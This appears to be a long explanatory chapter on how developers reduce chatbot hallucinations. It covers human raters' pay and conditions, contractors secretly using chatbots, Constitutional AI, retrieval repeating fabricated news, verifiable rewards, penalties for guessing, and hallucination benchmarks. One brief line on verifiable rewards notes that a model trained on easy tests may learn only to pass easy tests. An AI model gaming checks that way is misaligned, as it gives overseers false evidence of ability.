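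Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. That is a fair defence for ratings of layout, but a layperson rating an answer about drug doses can tell only whether it is clear, not whether the dose is right. Even if such ratings never enter training, they could make a fluent wrong answer look good when Google compares two versions of a model.

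Raters can fill some gaps in their knowledge by asking colleagues. But in early 2025 GlobalLogic banned its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members used them to circulate a survey about pay and conditions. Fraizer adds that content moderators may no longer ask each other too many questions, although they have to maintain 97% accuracy.

Almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay, according to AFP (2025). The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AFP that most data labellers have none of the protections of employees. An association of Kenyan labellers wants a code of conduct with employment contracts, equitable pay, breaks and psychological support.

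### Time and training in the American survey

The problem goes beyond Google. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these workers felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

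Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Counting three unpaid hours a week would lower the hourly rate from $15 to about $13.60, and counting eight would lower it to about $11.80.

The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part, and the percentages may not hold for all American data workers. But the complaint about time is consistent with the experiment in which people had three minutes to judge answers about long passages and got more than 40% of them wrong.

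### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media described part of OpenAI's current rating work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Each task has three stages:

1. The contractor reads the user's prompt.
2. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want.
3. The contractor rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

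According to an instruction guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives "helpful and accurate assistance" and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Accuracy is only one of several qualities that raters consider. They also try to make ChatGPT less likely to present itself as human and less sycophantic, a fault that earlier human ratings probably made worse. A contractor can usually spot flattery by reading the answer, but often has to check another source to spot a false date.

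The arrangement also affects users' privacy. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, though it acknowledges that the model can miss some details. Contractors have read messages that users asked ChatGPT to keep private. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Raters who use chatbots

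A rating adds little human judgement if the rater got it from a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

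Other contractors check for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many dashes or suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detection software, which is unreliable according to their instructions. Mercor, which supplies some of the workers, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and it immediately removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published a count, so the share of ratings that come from chatbots is unknown.

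A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. Random choices probably do less damage than chatbot answers. Suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer Canberra to Sydney as the capital of Australia, and then a fifth of all the raters stop being careful:

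| What that fifth does | Ratings for Canberra |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 58% |
| Copies a chatbot that answers "Canberra" | 68% |
| Copies a chatbot that answers "Sydney" | 48% |

Raters who choose at random weaken the majority but don't reverse it. When raters use the same chatbot, the ratings improve if the chatbot is right, but the majority can reverse if it is wrong. These errors occur on the questions for which the developer most needs an independent opinion.

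Pressure to work quickly makes chatbots more tempting. A retail expert who talked to Dzieza was writing requests that a model would fail to answer correctly. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The expert turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they could not answer it. The result may still have been a useful test, because a model had to fail the request no matter who wrote it. Copying a chatbot's facts into a golden output would be worse, because nothing in the task would expose a mistake.

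### What the work pays

ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes interviews with annotators who mostly do general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally receive as little as A$6 a day. Specialists in richer countries can earn A$400–800 an hour for tasks that are rare and hard to get.

In 2023 TIME covered a study by Fairwork, a project that scores platforms on their treatment of workers. The study found that 250 workers on five platforms spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks such as looking for work. They earned an average of $2.15 an hour including unpaid time, which implies about $2.94 for each paid hour.

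Experts can earn much more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and beyond for specialists who include programmers, lawyers and investment bankers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that different platforms advertise. These figures are for roles listed between 7 November and 4 December 2026:

| Field | Lowest advertised platform median, per hour | Highest advertised platform median, per hour |
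|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |

Pay differs between platforms partly because they hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform typically advertises more than four times as much as the lowest-paying one for the same kind of work.

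An advertised rate is also a poor guide to annual income. Dzieza describes a writer called Katya (a pseudonym) whose first project at Mercor paused after two days and never restarted. A later project was almost identical but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. Another worker, Chris, turned off the time-tracking software to read instructions and finish slow tasks unpaid, for fear of being removed from the project. The data companies say they need this software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

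### The price of checking a claim

Mercor's median advertised rate for red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad answers) is $50 an hour for roles open to US residents. At that rate, if checking a claim took ten minutes, each check would cost about $8.30, and a million would cost about $8.3 million. Ten minutes is an assumption, since a check may take anywhere from seconds for the capital of Australia to an hour for a point of tax law.

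The cost also depends on who does the checking. A million ten-minute checks would cost $2.7 million at GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour, and $50 million at the $300 an hour that the platform Surge AI advertises for law, medicine and finance.

These sums leave out the intermediary's share and the cost of any second opinion. OpenAI paid Sama six to nine times as much per hour as the workers took home. In a newer OpenAI project called Stagecraft, 3,000 to 4,000 specialists earn at least $50 an hour for writing simulations of their work. Each submission goes through three reviews, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026).

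A large laboratory could afford a million checks, but they would cover only a tiny fraction of its chatbot's use. Cox reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and the number has since grown. Checking one claim a week for each of those 900 million users would cost about $7.5 billion a week and take 3.75 million people working full time. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If they all spent 40 hours a week checking claims, they could check one claim a week for every 125 of those ChatGPT users.

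Developers can therefore check only a tiny sample of what a chatbot writes. Paying for those checks is worthwhile only if training on the sample also improves answers that nobody checked. Correcting isolated facts, such as strangers' birthdays, is unlikely to improve answers about other such facts, although thousands of these corrections might teach the model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people.

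Popular misconceptions cost much less to deal with because the same ones keep coming up. Checking one answer to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions would cost about $6,800 at the $50 rate.

### From rating answers to writing principles

Developers can also have a model do the rating, an approach called AI feedback. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an influential version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. People wrote a short list of principles, and models did most of the remaining work:

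1. A model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer under one of the principles and rewrote it.
2. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model wrote pairs of answers to further prompts, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle.
4. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI had used its raters' choices.

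Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness, but it replaced human labels for harm with AI feedback. This could spare people some of the reading that the workers in Kenya had done.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Tong Mu and colleagues described in 2024, break the desired behaviour into small statements about a reply, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates whether each statement is true of the reply, and a formula combines the estimates into a score that OpenAI adds to the ordinary reward. People still write the statements and label a small set of examples, which OpenAI used to tune the model's prompts.

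Both methods mainly address harm and how a model refuses. AI feedback is easier to use for tone and conduct than for facts, because a model can detect an apology by reading the reply but needs information from outside the reply to check a birthday.

Rubrics can extend the approach to facts, because an expert can write the correct answer into the rubric. They also spread the cost of the expert's time over many answers. At $50 an hour, a task that takes three and a half to eight hours costs $175 to $400. If a model then used the resulting rubric to grade 1,000 answers to the same prompt, the human labour would cost 18 to 40 cents per answer, compared with $8.30 for a separate check of one claim.

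This changes the work but does not end it. People write the principles, rubrics and golden outputs, look for problems that models still get wrong, and check one another's submissions. They also still do ordinary rating, as Project Lily shows.

### When the rater is a model

A grading model's errors can affect its ratings. If it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will tend to prefer answers that name Sydney, and training will make those answers more probable. Only some human raters make this mistake, but a single model may repeat it in every comparison, so a thousand of its ratings on that question may provide little more information than one.

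Using a different model as the grader helps less with popular misconceptions, which both models may have learned, than with random slips.

A rubric such as "names Canberra" removes this problem because the grader only has to match the answer to the rubric. The grader can still misread a complicated answer, and it will apply any mistake the expert made in the rubric. The rubric also covers only that question, so it doesn't help the grader check an answer about the capital of Kazakhstan.

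This also explains why companies use models as raters but forbid their human workers to use chatbots. A laboratory can get a model's opinion directly and cheaply. It pays experts for knowledge the model lacks, and an expert who fills a rubric with facts copied from a chatbot doesn't provide that knowledge.

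## Other sources of correction: search, checkable answers and rewards for abstaining

A hand-written rule contains only what its author knew, and a rating only what the rater knew or looked up. Developers also use three methods that get their information about truth from somewhere else:

| Method | Where its information about truth comes from |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The people who write them |
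| Search | The pages that the search finds |
| Checkable answers | A computation, such as running a program |
| Rewards for abstaining | An answer key in training or testing, and afterwards the model's own signs of doubt |

### How search brings facts into the prompt

Retrieval means finding documents that bear on a question and giving them to the model. It usually takes four steps:

1. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and stores an embedding of each. A chatbot that searches the web relies on a search engine's index instead.
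2. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a search query, which a language model often writes.
3. The search program returns the passages that match the query best.
4. The system puts these passages into the prompt, and the model predicts an answer from the whole text.

The two-worlds argument does not apply to retrieval, since a model whose training corpus ends in June can name a mayor who took office in July if one of the retrieved passages includes that fact.

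Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) found in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* that retrieval raised a model's accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%. Retrieval did not eliminate errors, and they cite a study in which commercial legal research tools still hallucinated in 17–33% of cases.

How much search helps depends largely on the collection being searched. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims with and without summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect judge. The best setup scored 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them. The researchers concluded that what limits models is "whether they have access to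 the right information in the first place".

A summary of a fact check presumably includes the verdict, so the models mostly had to match each claim to the right article. PolitiFact's journalists had already found out what was true. Retrieval from such a collection therefore still needs human labour, but one article can correct any number of answers, however users word their questions.

### How a system repeats the falsehoods it finds

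The search program ranks passages by how well they match the query, and the model then predicts tokens as usual. Neither step tests whether a passage is true. A question about an invented event tends to match the pages where it originated, because few other pages use the same words.

Euronews (2025) describes a case of this. Someone fabricated a news report, imitating the Romanian outlet Digi24, in which the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It included AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the claim as fact. Several of them linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Russian influence operation.

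NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 but answered every question a year later, after they had adopted web search. Over the same year, the share of responses that repeated the false claim nearly doubled, to 35%. If all the other responses corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from about half to 65%.

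*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a newer test, in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did, so they were evidently doing more than repeating the first search result. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

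A system can also find a sound source and misreport it. In a study by 22 public broadcasters, four AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part. Journalists also judged the answers on sourcing and context, so the share containing a false statement was probably lower.

### Full Fact's test before and after publication

In August 2026 the British charity Full Fact published a test that comes close to an experiment on retrieval. Since February, its reporters had written a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to AI models just before their article appeared, then again once it was online. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro).

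In the first five months they identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. The first 33 entries contain 60 wrong answers because many cover more than one model. Grok appears in 23 of those entries and ChatGPT in nine. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from these counts. The questions were also harder than average, since they concerned claims that professional fact-checkers had thought worth investigating.

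Twenty-seven of the 33 entries concern pictures or videos, such as a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. That makes the test a poor measure of how well models recognise fake images. But a model that could not open a picture could have reported this instead of labelling the picture real.

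After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, perhaps because search had found the new article. But two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had invented for Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was mayor.

One Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, then added a claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. As evidence, it linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

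Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested them. Full Fact's articles were presumably online by then, so Google's check doesn't show how the website would have responded on the day a claim began to spread.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a separate Full Fact project on more ordinary questions, fact-checkers asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions, but the models sometimes presented old figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Both mistakes can come from pages that were accurate when written.

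### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with a program. For a coding problem, it works like this:

1. The model writes several programs for the same problem.
2. A computer runs each one on test inputs and compares the results with the required outputs.
3. Programs that pass get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training makes the tokens of the rewarded programs more probable.

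Training a model on programs checked by tests can raise its success rate on a problem it solves only once in a hundred attempts, without anyone showing it a solution. Running the programs shows which attempts are right. Even if every web page on a subject contained the same bug, a program with that bug would fail a test that exposed it. The tests have to be good, though, since a model trained on easy tests may learn only to pass easy tests.

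A proof checker is stricter. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, and its checker rejects a proof if any step does not follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A developer can reward a model in training for proofs that pass, or use the checker as the final test of a new result.

Such checking can establish results that people don't already believe. Suppose most mathematicians expect a conjecture to be true, but a model finds a disproof and writes it in Lean. A model that only reproduced the balance of opinion in its corpus would still call the conjecture true, but Lean would accept the disproof if every step followed.

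People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the English description claims, because Lean checks only the formal one.

### Why most facts have no such checker

A proof and its axioms contain everything needed to judge the proof, but no program can calculate that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which was decided in 1908, or the date of a stranger's birth, which somebody had to witness and record. A program can look up such facts only if someone has already entered them in a database. Many other claims are too vague to look up. To check whether a minister "broke a promise", people would first have to agree on what the promise was.

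Ackermann and Emanuilov built a checker, the "Licensing Oracle", for facts that exist in a database. It converts each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Danube, flows through, Austria). It then checks the claim against a knowledge graph, which is a database of such links, and against general rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. The system outputs the claim if it passes and abstains otherwise.

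In tests, the system gave no false answers and was 89.1% accurate, almost the same as ordinary retrieval. But the tests assumed that it always extracted the claims correctly from the model's text. The graph also drew on DBpedia, which takes its data from Wikipedia, so a mistake in Wikipedia could pass the check. This kind of checker relies on the database's editors, rather than a computation, for information about what is true.

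Training on mathematics and code may still help models get other facts right, because it encourages them to reason before they answer, which helps them recall facts they have stored.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. Even a random date for a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A verifiable reward has the same flaw if it gives 1 for a correct solution and 0 for both a wrong solution and an admission of failure.

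Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations that popular leaderboards use and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a model to grade answers out of ten. "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair answer with some factual errors might get a 5 or 6.

Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a method that replaces errors with abstentions can appear to make the model worse. Adding a separate test for hallucination would do little to change this if the main tests kept rewarding guesses.

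### How large a penalty should be

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that has a probability p of being right expects to earn

p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > L/(1 + L)

If developers want a model to answer only when it is more than t confident, they can set t equal to L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

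L = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

In the 2025 preprint of this work, OpenAI misprinted the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

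Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so the model can adjust to it. No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous, while a wrong expansion of an acronym does little damage. A developer can get the same effect by giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues worded the scoring this way in their main experiment.

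### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its results under a consistency check like the one in NeMo Guardrails. For the check, the model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. The system kept the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

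Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The last column is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right answers, scoring not stated | Right answers, no penalty stated as the rule | Right minus wrong, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
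| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

When the prompt did not state the scoring, the check made every model less accurate, but it also reduced false answers from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed between a third and two thirds of the false answers.

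When the scoring was stated, the check improved every result. The column without a penalty is not quite comparable with the others, because there the models were told never to abstain. The check therefore chose the better of the two answers instead of withholding both.

Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones rose from 5 points when the prompt gave no scoring to 18 when it announced a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Grok's rose from 2 to 22. The models did this without retraining, so they could already adjust how often they abstained, but they did not adjust enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, all four models scored below the zero they would have got by always answering "I don't know".

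A comparison of two smaller models suggests that much abstention avoids wrong answers. When the prompt didn't say how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the prompt told both to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's additional answers were right less than a tenth of the time, so it had given up few correct answers by abstaining.

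The experiment changed the prompts rather than the training. To use penalties in training, a developer would need questions with known answers, because a program cannot penalise an error it cannot identify. The model would then have to learn to be cautious on other questions too, perhaps by using the signal of familiarity that researchers have found inside some models. This does not always work. Ackermann and Emanuilov trained a Gemma model to abstain, and its abstentions had a precision of only 56.7%. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a chatbot to be.

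### What a hallucination rate measures

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and aims at facts that only an expert would know. Models get no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The test defines

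hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The rate applies to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, and 86% of 43% is 37%. So about 37% of all its answers were wrong. The same arithmetic works for other models, and where Artificial Analysis gave only the hallucination rate and the net score (right minus wrong), the other figures follow from those two:

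| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to the 30 questions it abstained on, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate is 20 out of 20, or 100%.

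An updated model can also give more right answers and more wrong ones, with little change in its net score. In September Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 but had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% compared with 63.6%. Both models' results work out to a net score of about 43.

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. Results from this version are not directly comparable with older ones because the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, which means that at most 4% of all their answers were wrong. A low rate does not prove that a model has stored many facts. The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is very small, going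 by its name, and probably abstains on most questions because it has stored few of the answers.

Some leaderboards have begun to include hallucination in their scores. In the general index that Artificial Analysis launched in October, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of a model's score and avoiding hallucination another 5%. This partly addresses the complaint by Kalai and colleagues, although most of the index still measures whether models succeed at tasks.

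Laboratories' own published figures can also be hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September. Early copies of the page gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a copy from later the same afternoon gave 2%. The reported rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the models' performance, but it continued to change the reported hallucination rate afterwards.

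Both versions of the figures show a large improvement from Sol to Astra. But Astra's 2% can't be fairly compared with Fable 5.2's 57% without knowing which questions OpenAI asked, whether the model could search, and what OpenAI divided the errors by. Fable's figure is 12% if the denominator is all the questions, which Artificial Analysis chose because they are difficult for models.
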